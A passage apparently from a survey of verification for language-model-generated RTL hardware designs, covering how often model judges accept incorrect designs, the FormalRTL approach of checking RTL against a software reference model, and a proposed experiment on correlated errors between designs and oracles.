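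Alvanaki and colleagues' data also hint that a judge from a different model family does not necessarily catch more errors. They asked four language models to judge designs without running them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 37% of its own incorrect designs, and Gemini accepted 48% of them. Claude accepted fewer than 4%, but it also rejected most of the correct designs. The judge's strictness mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the model that wrote the design.

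The approach in the last row of the table does not rely on a language model's reading of the specification. In *FormalRTL* (2026), a software reference model guides the design, and a formal tool compares the finished RTL with it. When the tool finds an input on which they differ, an agent uses that input to debug the circuit. The system has produced designs of more than 1,000 lines. Zheng and colleagues describe such software models as executable specifications. This is the strongest option for a user who already has a trusted program, such as the C code of an algorithm that is to become a chip. Anyone else still has to obtain a correct reference model. *FormalRTL* also notes a shortage of maintained open-source tools that can compare C with RTL.

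Nobody appears to have measured how much each kind of separation between design and oracle contributes in RTL. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by collecting wrong designs from one model and having oracles written for the same specifications in four ways: in the same conversation, in a fresh one, in Python instead of Verilog, and by a model from a different family. The researcher would then count how often each oracle's expected output exactly matches the design's wrong output, and compare that count with the number expected if the errors were independent. Knight and Leveson's equivalent figures were 1,255 observed and about 126 expected.
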